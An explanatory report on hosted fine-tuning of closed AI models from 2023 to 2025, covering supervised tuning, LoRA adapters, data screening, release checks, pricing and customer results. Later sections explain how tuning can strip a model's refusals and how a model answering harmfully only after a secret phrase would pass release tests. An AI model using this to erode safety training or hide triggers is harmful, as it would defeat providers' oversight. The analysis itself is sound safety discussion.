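# Hosted fine-tuning of closed AI models: from supervised to reinforcement tuning, 2023 to 2025

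## What a customer can change through a hosted fine-tuning service

In hosted fine-tuning, a provider further trains its AI model on its servers at a customer's request and keeps the model's weights. The customer supplies the training data, pays for the job, and gets a private version of the model that it can query over the internet but cannot download. The released model from which the job starts is the *base model*, and the private version is the *tuned model*. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI, Google and Amazon ran such services for language models, and Microsoft offered tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. OpenAI is now winding its service down. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to the most common method, new customers can no longer join, but existing ones can still start jobs for some months.

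### Prompting and tuning

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the calculation. A prompt changes only the input text, so the next request starts from the same weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights or adds new ones alongside them, so it affects every later request.

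A customer can train a model on far more examples than fit into one request. OpenAI's *Model optimization* notes that tuning can also make a small, cheap model good enough at one task when a larger model would cost too much. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to tuning in August 2023, it reported that early testers had cut their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model. The prompt still matters after tuning. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* warns that a tuned chat model may do worse if its standing instructions differ from those in the training data. Google Cloud tells customers to start with prompting and to tune only if errors remain, ideally with at least 100 labelled examples.

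An imaginary insurer that handles home and motor claims will serve as the example customer. It wants a model to sort each new claim into one of three queues (pay, investigate or refuse) and write a few sentences explaining the decision. It has several thousand old claims on file, each with an adjuster's decision and notes, and many with photographs. It could include its rules and perhaps a dozen old claims in the prompt with each new claim, or it could fine-tune the model on the whole archive.

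The default method at OpenAI is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Write $x$ for the claim and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the adjuster's answer. The training software then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 ≈ 0.92. Raising the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95 lowers the loss to about 0.16. For each weight it may adjust, the software calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly that way. It then repeats the process with the next examples.

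Each token in the adjuster's answer contributes one term to the sum. An answer might use two tokens for the decision and eighty for the explanation, so nearly all of the terms would concern the explanation. Each probability also depends on the adjuster's earlier words rather than on words the model would have written, so the training rewards imitation. The sum doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct or whether it is related to how the model reached its decision.

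### A tuning job from start to finish

The insurer first converts its archive into a text file with one example per line. Each line holds a short conversation, with the claim as the user's message and the adjuster's decision and explanation as the model's reply. OpenAI requires at least ten lines. If the adjusters' notes are too terse to serve as explanations, the insurer can have a larger model write better ones, keep those that meet its standard and train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. It can also exclude a reply from training by giving it a weight of 0 instead of 1, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* explains, but the weight applies to whole messages, not single words. The insurer then uploads the file and starts the job by specifying the file, a base model and a training method.

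The provider screens the data before training. In 2023 OpenAI passed training files through its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content, and through a second system that ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar filter for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. The job fails if the filter finds such content above a severity threshold, which customers cannot change. The customer then gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft charges nothing.

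Training then runs through the file, usually more than once, and each full pass is called an *epoch*. The customer can set the number of epochs, the number of examples in each update (the batch size) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, or leave all of these to the provider. These jobs can be tiny. A sample record in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a job that ran for ten epochs on GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model of its family, used 1,700 training tokens in total and finished about fifteen minutes after the customer created it.

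During training, the insurer can watch the loss on the training examples and on a separate set of held-back claims. If the training loss keeps falling while the loss on the held-back claims rises, the model is *overfitting*, which means it is memorising old claims and getting worse at new ones. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore save a usable copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, at the end of every epoch and keep the last three, so the insurer can go back to an earlier one without paying for another run.

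The provider then tests the tuned model for harmful output. OpenAI assesses each model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, advice on illicit acts, and sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold, and a model that fails too many test examples in any one category cannot be deployed. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and stores only whether the model is deployable. These tests don't measure how well the model sorts claims, so the insurer has to check that itself, using the claims it held back.

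A model that passes goes into private use. At OpenAI, the insurer receives a model name beginning with "ft:" and uses it in its requests in place of the base model's name. Google places the tuned model at an address inside the customer's own cloud project, as Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes for one of its methods. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers, Amazon's cloud division AWS stores and manages the tuned model, according to its *Encryption of custom models*. The insurer never holds the weights in any of these arrangements, so its model lasts only as long as the provider keeps running it. OpenAI will keep tuned models available only until it retires their base models.

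### Adapters

Keeping a separate full copy of the model for every customer would be very expensive. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes, so tuned copies for a hundred customers would need 35 terabytes. The usual solution is an *adapter*, a small set of added weights trained while the base model's weights stay fixed.

The most common kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices, and each matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $Wx$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

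$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, where $r$, the *rank*, is small. In GPT-3 $d$ is 12,288, so $W$ holds about 151 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 4 together hold about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to the base model when training begins. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, which reduced the customer-specific part to 35 megabytes. A hundred tuned models then take up about 354 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the one shared base model.

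Besides saving storage, adapters can help the provider answer many customers' requests at once. The provider could add $BA$ into $W$ ahead of time, which makes a tuned model exactly as fast as the base, but then every customer would need a full copy again. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two parts separate. It calculates $Wx$, which takes most of the computation, for a mixed batch of requests together, and then adds each customer's much smaller computation, $BAx$. It stores the adapters in the machine's ordinary memory and copies them to the graphics processor (GPU) only when a request needs them. On open models of the Llama family, it served thousands of adapters from a single GPU, with up to four times the throughput of a simple multi-adapter set-up of vLLM, a widely used serving program.

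At least two of the commercial services train an adapter for each customer and leave the shared model's weights frozen. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes Google's service as of July 2023. The shared model loads its weights at start-up, each request carries the customer's adapter, and the model uses the adapter for that request alone. Only that customer can use the adapter. Microsoft also trains adapters, using LoRA. Each adapter takes up a few megabytes and requires some extra arithmetic, which largely explains how companies could offer fine-tuning on large models at all.

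### Six limits on the space of modifications

The tuned models that a customer could produce within the limits of a service form its *space of modifications*. Six limits fix its extent.

1. Which base models the customer may start from. In AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the list of tunable models has a single entry from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, available in one American region.
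2. What kind of training signal the service accepts: example answers, pairs of answers with one marked as better, or scores from a grader that the customer defines.
3. Which types of data may go in. Google Cloud takes text, images, audio, video and documents for supervised tuning of its Gemini models, but Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* allows only text for training on pairs.
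4. How much training the customer may do, which covers the number and length of examples, the epochs and the size of the adapter. In late 2025 Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples of up to 131,072 tokens each, and offered adapter sizes up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only up to 8 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.
5. What the provider screens out of the data before training.
6. What the provider checks before it releases the tuned model.

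More formally, let $J$ be the set of jobs that the service accepts. A job combines a base model $b$, a signal $s$, a dataset $d$ and settings $h$, and $T(b,s,d,h)$ is the model that comes out of it. The space of modifications is then

$$M = \{\,T(b,s,d,h) : (b,s,d,h) \in J,\; d \text{ passes the screen},\; T(b,s,d,h) \text{ passes the release check}\,\}$$

The first four limits together determine $J$. OpenAI lists four methods, each with its own eligible models. Customers can train the GPT-4.1 family on example answers and preference pairs, but training on images requires GPT-4o, and training on scores works only with o4-mini, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. An insurer that wanted to train a model on photographs and also train it on scores for the resulting explanations could not do so, because OpenAI does not offer both methods on the same model.

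Suppose a service accepts only text. The insurer's motor claims come with photographs, but it can train only on what the adjusters wrote about them. One photograph shows a dent with rust in it, so the damage must be older than the accident in the claim. The adjuster refused the claim without mentioning the rust, so the refusal looks arbitrary from the text alone. Now suppose the provider starts to accept images and changes nothing else. Every text-only job is still possible, so $M$ still contains every model it did before, along with all the models that come from training on photographs paired with decisions. Some of those new models could learn the link between rust and refusal, which the text-only file did not contain.

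The set grows in this way only if the other five limits stay the same. If a provider adds a training method and withdraws a base model in the same month, its customers gain some possibilities and lose others, and the number of options offered is a poor guide to which change matters more.

### What the interface permits and what a customer achieves

$M$ contains every model that some permitted job would produce, even if that job needs data no real customer has. The insurer can get only a much smaller set of these models.

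OpenAI and Microsoft both set a minimum of ten training examples, but Microsoft states that ten are too few to influence the model's responses noticeably, and recommends hundreds or thousands. OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples, and advises customers to rethink the task before collecting more if their first 50 good examples have no effect.

The quality of the archive also limits how well the tuned model can perform. OpenAI notes that if the people who produced the training data agreed on only 70% of the passages to extract from a text, the model will probably not do better than that. The insurer's adjusters surely disagree about borderline claims too. If they wrote careful explanations mainly when they refused a claim, and the insurer trains on the carefully explained cases, the tuned model will refuse too often. Very long examples are also a problem, because OpenAI cuts off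 the end of any example longer than 65,536 tokens. The decision and explanation come at the end of a claim file, so the example would lose the part that the insurer wanted the model to reproduce.

An adapter contains so few weights that its size could limit what customers can achieve. The best evidence on this comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines ran in 2025 on open Llama and Qwen models, with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA did as well as training every weight on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. If closed models behave like these open ones, an adapter should easily have enough capacity for a few thousand insurance claims. Adapters confined to the model's attention layers, which relate the tokens of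 a text to one another, did clearly worse than adapters of equal size in its other main layers. Microsoft offers no setting for choosing the layers, so the insurer could not control this.

The explanations are harder to get right than the sorting. Google Cloud says supervised tuning leaves out the thinking process of models that have one, and suggests turning thinking off or to its lowest setting for tuned tasks. The insurer would get explanations in the style of its adjusters, but the training would not have covered the reasoning that is supposed to support them.

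Screening can also block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) reported that a job to train a classifier had failed because the screen flagged some of the data as violent, although the classifier needed those examples. Ayala's organisation had permission to adjust the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not cover the screen on training data. An insurer with injury claims in its training data could run into the same problem.

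The release check does not always give the same result. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described retraining GPT-4.1 mini with a dataset that had passed before, using the same settings and random seed, and seeing the new model fail. A respondent said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying the rejected job.

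## OpenAI's supervised tuning, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1

In early 2023, OpenAI offered tuning for four sizes of GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. These were completion models, which OpenAI had trained to continue whatever text they received, not to hold a conversation. Given a question, such a model might answer it or might add three more questions in the same style. Tuning was a natural way to make it do one job reliably, but the insurer would have had to use its file to teach the model even that a decision follows a claim.

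OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models and services, gives training prices from $0.40 per million tokens for ada to $30 for davinci. It lists no training prices for the InstructGPT models OpenAI also sold, which the company had trained further to follow instructions. On 6 July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down all four completion models on 4 January 2024. Models that customers had tuned through the old service would stop working the same day, so their owners had to train new ones.

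OpenAI released the replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, on 22 August 2023. They were also completion models, and customers could use them as they were or fine-tune them. OpenAI named no particular uses for them. In October 2024 it stopped accepting new training jobs on both and pointed customers to GPT-4o mini.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 2023

On the same day in August 2023, OpenAI opened tuning of its chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers generally after a private beta. OpenAI said customers could tune the model to follow instructions more closely, such as always replying in German when asked to, to keep to an output format such as JSON, a structured text format that other software can read, and to adopt a company's tone of voice. These uses affect how the model answers more than what it says. OpenAI also said a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match or beat GPT-4 on "certain narrow tasks",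 but published no scores.

A training example could hold about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, twice as many as before. That was enough for a simple motor claim but not for one with long correspondence. In October 2023 OpenAI added support for function calling, so a training example could show the model requesting an action from the customer's software, such as looking up a policy number. In November it raised the limit to 16,000 tokens at no extra charge.

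Training on a file of 100,000 tokens for three epochs cost only $2.40, but each token then cost eight times as much on the tuned model as on the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. At August 2023 prices, a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer cost $0.0017 on the untuned model. On the tuned model it cost $0.0028, even if tuning let the customer cut the prompt by 90%, the best result that OpenAI's testers reported. At those prices, tuning saved money only for customers with very long prompts and very short answers, or for those who would otherwise have paid for GPT-4. OpenAI cut both prices in November 2023, after which the request cost $0.0009 on the tuned model with the shortened prompt and $0.0012 on the untuned one.

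The job site Indeed tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write short explanations of why a job suited a particular person, and shortened its prompts by 80%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the savings let Indeed go from sending under a million of these messages a month to about 20 million.

### Tuning a model that already refuses

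Davinci was a completion model that had not learned to refuse requests, so customers who tuned it had no refusals to remove. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The weights that store this training also produce the model's format and tone, so letting customers tune the model also let them alter its safety training. OpenAI evidently foresaw this problem, since in its July 2023 announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, it described its work as "safely enabling" tuning for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

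The loss from the previous section shows why refusals are vulnerable. Suppose someone asks how to stage a car accident, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.01 as the first word of its reply, because it usually refuses. If a training file pairs this request with a reply that begins with "Sure", that token adds −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. Training pushes up a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push towards "Sure" is about ten times as strong. Examples that contradict the model's earlier training therefore change it most per token.

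Some customers have good reasons to do this. The insurer's fraud team may need a model that will discuss staged accidents and faked injuries in detail, which a cautious chat model may decline to do. The training loss is computed the same way for that team as for a fraudster, so any distinction between them has to come from the checks around the training.

### GPT-4: experimental access and custom models

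In August 2023 OpenAI promised tuning for GPT-4 that autumn, but on 6 November it announced only an experimental access programme. Developers already tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo would be able to apply through their account page as the "quality and safety" of GPT-4 tuning improved. The programme covered text only, and OpenAI named no uses for it.

OpenAI said preliminary results showed that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 Turbo before tuning meaningfully improved on the base model, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had made substantial gains. It gave no figures, did not describe the tasks, and was no more specific about safety. GPT-4 probably gained less because it already followed instructions and kept to formats well when prompted, which left less for tuning to improve. The claim that a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match GPT-4 on narrow tasks fits this reading. OpenAI repeated the finding almost word for word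 in August 2024, in *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*.

GPT-4 was also expensive to tune. Training cost $90 per million tokens, compared with $8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and using the tuned model cost $45 per million input tokens and $90 per million output tokens. A customer who needed more training runs to see any gain would have paid over eleven times as much for each run on the same data.

On the same day in November 2023, OpenAI launched its Custom Models programme for a few organisations. A dedicated group of OpenAI researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for the customer's field. They could change every step of the training, from additional pre-training on the customer's documents to a custom round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Selected customers could therefore get reinforcement learning some eighteen months before OpenAI sold it as a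 self-service method. The customer would have exclusive access to the model, and OpenAI promised not to reuse the customer's data elsewhere.

OpenAI's Custom Models programme required a proprietary dataset of billions of tokens, and OpenAI called it "very limited (and expensive)". The Decoder's *Here are some news from OpenAI's dev days* reported a starting price of two million dollars and a minimum of one billion tokens. The article calls this GPT-4 fine-tuning, but the data requirement and the exclusive access match the Custom Models programme. One pass over a billion tokens at the self-service rate for GPT-4 would have cost $90,000, so the price evidently covered much more than an ordinary tuning job. The insurer would not have qualified, because five thousand claims of a thousand tokens each come to five million tokens, one two-hundredth of the reported minimum.

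By 4 April 2024, OpenAI had met dozens of potential customers and split the programme in two. *Assisted fine-tuning* was for organisations that needed help with their data and evaluation, or wanted settings the public service lacked, including adapter-style methods at a larger scale. A *custom-trained model* was for organisations with millions of examples or billions of tokens that wanted to teach a model new knowledge.

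OpenAI's example of assisted fine-tuning was SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company that wanted a model for customer service in Korean. The two companies spent several weeks tuning GPT-4, which is consistent with OpenAI's remark that GPT-4 took more effort to tune. Compared with untuned GPT-4, the quality of conversation summaries rose by 35%, accuracy in recognising what a customer wanted rose by 33%, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. These gains show that GPT-4 could benefit from tuning, but their size is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not describe the tests or say how well it had prompted the untuned model.

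The example of a custom-trained model came from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey had tried prompting, ordinary tuning and retrieval (searching a document collection and adding what it finds to the prompt), but none gave the model enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens and changed several stages of training, using feedback from attorneys. The number of factual responses rose by 83%, and attorneys preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Harvey's case shows a limit of the self-service product, where customers could change how a model wrote by uploading a file of example answers but needed a different kind of training to teach it a whole new field.

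Ordinary customers got more modest additions in April 2024. OpenAI began saving a checkpoint after every epoch and calculating loss and accuracy on all the held-back examples instead of a sample. Customers could also set training options from a web page and compare two models side by side. These tools made it easier to find a good model among those customers could already train. By then, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. The page containing that prediction now opens with a notice that the service is closing.

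### GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, summer 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, on 18 July 2024 and opened it to tuning five days later. At first, only customers in usage tiers 4 and 5, the heaviest users, could take part, according to *Customize GPT-4o Mini with Fine-Tuning*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Fine Tuning for GPT4o Mini on Lower Tiers*, a thread on the same forum, a developer asked when customers in tiers 1 and 2 would get access, and learned that OpenAI had promised a gradual expansion but given no date. The expansion came four weeks later. OpenAI offered two million free training tokens a day until 23 September, but named no specific uses.

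The larger GPT-4o followed on 20 August 2024. Some customers had been tuning an earlier version of it in the experimental programme, and a handful of partners had tested the service for about two months. Now every developer in a paid tier could tune either model without having to apply, as GPT-4 had required. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes using fine-tuning to adjust the structure and tone of responses and to help the model follow complex instructions specific to a field. OpenAI added that a few dozen examples could be enough for strong results, and that the data still had to be text.

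Training GPT-4o cost $25 per million tokens. OpenAI recommended it over GPT-4 and said a tuned GPT-4o was more than ten times cheaper to run. At list prices, it was twelve times cheaper for input but only six times cheaper for output, so OpenAI's claim holds only when the prompt is much longer than the answer.

OpenAI presented two partners' results as evidence of what tuning could do. Cosine, which makes the coding assistant Genie, tuned GPT-4o on records of software engineers at work. Genie then solved 43.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and 30.08% of those in the larger SWE-bench Full, where the previous best score was 19.27%. Distyl, which builds AI systems for large companies, came first with 71.83% on BIRD-SQL, a test of turning questions into database queries on which humans score 92.96%.

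Both systems beat their competitors at the time, but neither result shows how much tuning contributed. Genie is a complete system that searches through code and edits it, and OpenAI gave no score for the same system with an untuned GPT-4o. SWE-bench Verified was also only a week old, so few competitors had had time to try it. Distyl led the next system by less than 1.5 percentage points, and that system ran on a much smaller model, granite-34b-code. SK Telecom's comparison with untuned GPT-4 lacks detail, but it is better evidence about tuning than either result.

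### The GPT-4.1 family, 2025

OpenAI's *Changelog*, its dated record of changes to its developer services, shows that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were open to supervised tuning on 14 April 2025, the day of their release. With GPT-4o, customers had waited 99 days between the model's release to developers and its general opening to tuning. Tuning for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-4.1 models, opened on 7 May. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reported that it was available to every paid tier.

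Tuning on example answers has the most obvious appeal for small models. In Sharma's forum announcement in *Fine-tuning updates*, OpenAI called nano its fastest and cheapest model. One developer replied that tuning would be a big help because nano was a "pretty weak model". OpenAI had similarly said that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gained more from tuning than GPT-4.

OpenAI says supervised tuning of all three models is best for classification, nuanced translation, producing output in a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions. Two of these four uses were on its list in August 2023. A customer could also start a job from a model it had already tuned, so the insurer could train last year's model further on this year's claims. The limit on example length grew more slowly than the limit on request length. The GPT-4.1 models accept requests of up to a million tokens,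 about fifteen times the limit for a training example.

### What OpenAI's safeguards can detect

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, the only safeguard it described was screening the training data, which it said was meant to preserve the default model's safety features. In August 2024 it said it also ran automated safety tests on tuned models continuously and monitored their use, though it may have begun testing earlier. Its later guide describes tests in 13 categories, which can block a model from deployment.

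The data screen checks the examples for unsafe content before training begins. It can catch a file that pairs requests for malware with working code, but not a file of individually acceptable examples that together weaken the model's refusals. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo after tuning on harmless datasets. The screen also has no information about the customer's purpose, so it can flag data from a firm training a classifier to recognise violent text.

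Tests on the finished model avoid the first of these problems because they measure the model's behavior, not the contents of the file. If harmless claims data had made the insurer's model more willing to give instructions for self-harm, a test with such requests could reveal it. But the tests can detect only behavior that their prompts trigger. A model that gave harmful answers only after a secret phrase would pass if no test prompt contained the phrase. The 13 categories also don't cover accuracy or fairness in decisions, so a model that refused valid claims from one district could pass them all. The pass thresholds also allow some harmful answers. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations.

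The tests can also raise false alarms. The GPT-4.1 mini model in the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, which failed in 2025 after passing before, had learned to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it, and nothing in that description suggests harm. OpenAI tells a customer which categories a model failed and suggests adding training examples based on its published rules for model behaviour. That advice helps when tuning has damaged the model, but it is little help when the test is wrong.

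Usage rules apply after deployment. OpenAI runs every tuned model on its own servers, so it can monitor real requests, including ones that no test anticipated. A secret phrase would appear in those requests when someone used it. But monitoring can detect misuse only after it has begun, and a single request may look innocent when the harm depends on what the customer later does with the answer. For example, a letter refusing a claim looks much the same whether or not the refusal is justified.

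### The six limits from 2023 to 2025

Between August 2023 and May 2025, the largest change in OpenAI's supervised tuning was in the base models. Models were still trained on example answers, and the data in these jobs was still text, since a function call is also text. The maximum length of an example grew about sixteenfold. OpenAI still described its data screen in general terms, but the release check became explicit.

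In the notation of the previous section, the insurer could keep its dataset $d$ and signal $s$ and replace only $b$. It could train GPT-4.1 in 2025 on the same file of claims it might have used for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, with little or no change. The resulting model would probably write better explanations and handle more unusual claims, because GPT-4.1 was already better at both before tuning. A competitor who only wrote a prompt could also get part of that improvement. If GPT-4.1 resembles GPT-4 in this respect, the tuned models improved while the advantage of tuning over prompting shrank. OpenAI published no comparison of tuned and untuned GPT-4.1, so its announcements are not enough to determine whether this happened.

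When OpenAI stopped new training on babbage-002 and davinci-002, customers lost the option of starting from a model without chat training. Every new supervised job on a text model then began from one that OpenAI had already taught how to converse and when to refuse, so the customer's examples had to either build on that training or counteract it.

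## Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic made far less available for fine-tuning than OpenAI did. Its customers could train only one model, Claude 3 Haiku, on example answers, and only through Amazon Bedrock. Haiku was the smallest and cheapest of the three Claude 3 models, which Anthropic released in early 2024. Tuning opened in preview on 10 July 2024, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), and customers had to ask Amazon for access. It became generally available on 1 November.

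### Who did what

Anthropic supplied the model and the tuning method, and Amazon ran the service. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Bedrock made a separate copy of the model for each customer, trained that copy and gave nobody else access to it. The training data stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Taken literally, a separate copy means a full second set of weights rather than an adapter on a shared model, but AWS does not describe the mechanism.

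Customers also had to reserve computing capacity before they could use a tuned model. They chose a number of units and a commitment term, and AWS quoted the price by the hour, day and month. The insurer from the earlier sections would have paid for its reserved capacity even overnight, when no claims came in. OpenAI charged for each token, so a customer with little traffic had a small bill.

Anthropic also set the rules for the data. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for jobs that automated tests have flagged as possibly inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS tells customers who see this error to check their files against Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if it persists.

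### What a customer could put in

A training file could hold between 32 and 10,000 examples, each shorter than 32,000 tokens. Validation examples counted towards the same 10,000. The insurer's several thousand claims would have fitted within this limit, but a company with a million claims could have used at most 1% of them. Customers could adjust the usual training settings and have training stop early once the validation loss stopped improving. The service ran only in the US West (Oregon) AWS region.

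Customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku only on text, although AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* shows that the model itself could read images. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it planned to add image support to fine-tuning, but there is no sign that it did. AWS described only text examples when the service became generally available, and its *Model requirements for training and validation datasets* lists image formats for Meta's Llama models but apparently none for Claude. Amazon has accepted no new tuning jobs for the model in Oregon since March 2026, so image tuning can no longer be added there.

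### What tuning achieved

Anthropic tuned Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums by identifying insults, threats and explicit content. It reported that accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6% and that each query used 85% fewer tokens. The token saving probably came mostly from a shorter prompt. The accuracy figures don't distinguish threats that the model missed from harmless comments that it flagged.

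Amazon's engineers published a more detailed test, which HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Best practices and lessons for fine-tuning Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku* (2024) reprints. They trained Haiku on 10,000 questions about financial tables and text and tested it on 3,572 others. The tuned model scored 91.2, compared with 73.2 for untuned Haiku, 76.3 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 83.0 for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

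The score, called F1, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This formula penalises long answers even when they are right. For a test question about how a company had adopted an accounting rule, the reference answer was "the modified retrospective method". Tuned Haiku gave only those four words and scored 100. Untuned Haiku put the same four words at the end of a sixteen-word sentence, so $R$ was 1, $P$ was 4/16 and the score was 40. On a subset of the test, tuning cut the average answer from 34 tokens to 22. Some of the 18-point gain therefore comes from shorter answers, and an instruction to answer in as few words as possible might have produced part of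 it without training.

Anthropic advertised tuning as a way for Haiku to acquire "specialized business knowledge", but Amazon's engineers gave a low chance of success to teaching a model new knowledge for use in general tasks. They rated the chance as high for a new skill, such as sorting support tickets, and very high for a format or tone. By that estimate, Haiku could have learned to sort the insurer's claims and write like its adjusters, but probably not motor insurance law. Harvey's experience with GPT-4 and case law was similar.

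### SK Telecom and the larger models

The customer results in Anthropic's announcement came from SK Telecom, which had also tuned GPT-4 with OpenAI. Eric Davis, a vice president at the company, said a tuned Claude model had increased positive feedback on SK Telecom's agents' responses by 73% and improved key performance indicators for telecoms tasks by 37%. He did not explain how the company had measured either figure. SK Telecom had also invested $100 million in Anthropic on top of an earlier stake, so its praise was not independent.

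Davis did not say which Claude model his company had tuned, and it may not have been Haiku. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *SK Telecom improves telco-specific Q&A by fine-tuning Anthropic’s Claude models*, a reprint of an account by Amazon and SK Telecom staff, describes fine-tuning Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model of the family. The model had to answer questions from technical documents and cite them correctly. Davis described summaries of customer calls, so these may have been separate projects.

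The Sonnet project separated the effect of tuning from that of better prompting, which few of the companies' published results do. The team first rewrote the prompt, then tuned the model as well:

| Improvement over the original model and prompt | New prompt | New prompt and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with reference answers in three-word sequences (ROUGE-3) | 38.3% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy of citations | 52.9% | 70.6% |

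Most of the improvement came from the prompt. Compared with the new prompt alone, tuning raised the overlap by about 14% (1.581 ÷ 1.383) and citation accuracy by about 12%.

The team also asked people to rank answers without knowing which model wrote them. A model tuned on 500 examples scored 85 points out of 160, against 84 for the untuned model. A model tuned on 2,000 examples scored 114. The score was 112 when Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 1,500 of the 2,000 examples, so a customer with few examples could apparently generate the rest. OpenAI's estimate that 50 to 100 examples bring improvements looks optimistic for a task like this.

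Sonnet was evidently tunable, but ordinary customers could not tune it. SK Telecom worked with specialists at Amazon's Generative AI Innovation Center, who had begun helping selected customers tune Claude models in early 2024. Amazon had all three Claude 3 models on Bedrock by 16 April that year, but the self-service product covered only Haiku. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out Sonnet and Opus, the largest model, and presented tuned Haiku as a cheaper and faster substitute for them.

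The financial test supports that argument for narrow tasks, since the tuned small model beat two larger untuned ones. Measuring what customers gave up would require comparing tuned Haiku with tuned Sonnet on the same task, but Amazon's engineers tested only untuned Sonnets. The insurer might have lost little on sorting and more on explaining unusual claims.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* describes a preview service that let customers use a larger Claude model indirectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote training examples, and Bedrock then trained Claude 3 Haiku on them. This automated data preparation, but the base model was still Claude 3 Haiku.

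### Anthropic's safety statement

Anthropic states in its announcement that its tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". This is the announcement's only sentence on harmful behaviour. The announcement includes no test results to support the claim and does not describe the technique.

*SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing defences against harmful tuning, explains that the claim needs support because a provider does not repeat its expensive training on human feedback after a customer's tuning job, and so assumes that the model's refusals will survive. Researchers had already seen GPT-3.5 Turbo lose some of its refusals after tuning on harmless data. Anthropic's technique may have prevented this, for example by mixing safety examples into each customer's data, but outsiders had no evidence beyond Anthropic's own statement.

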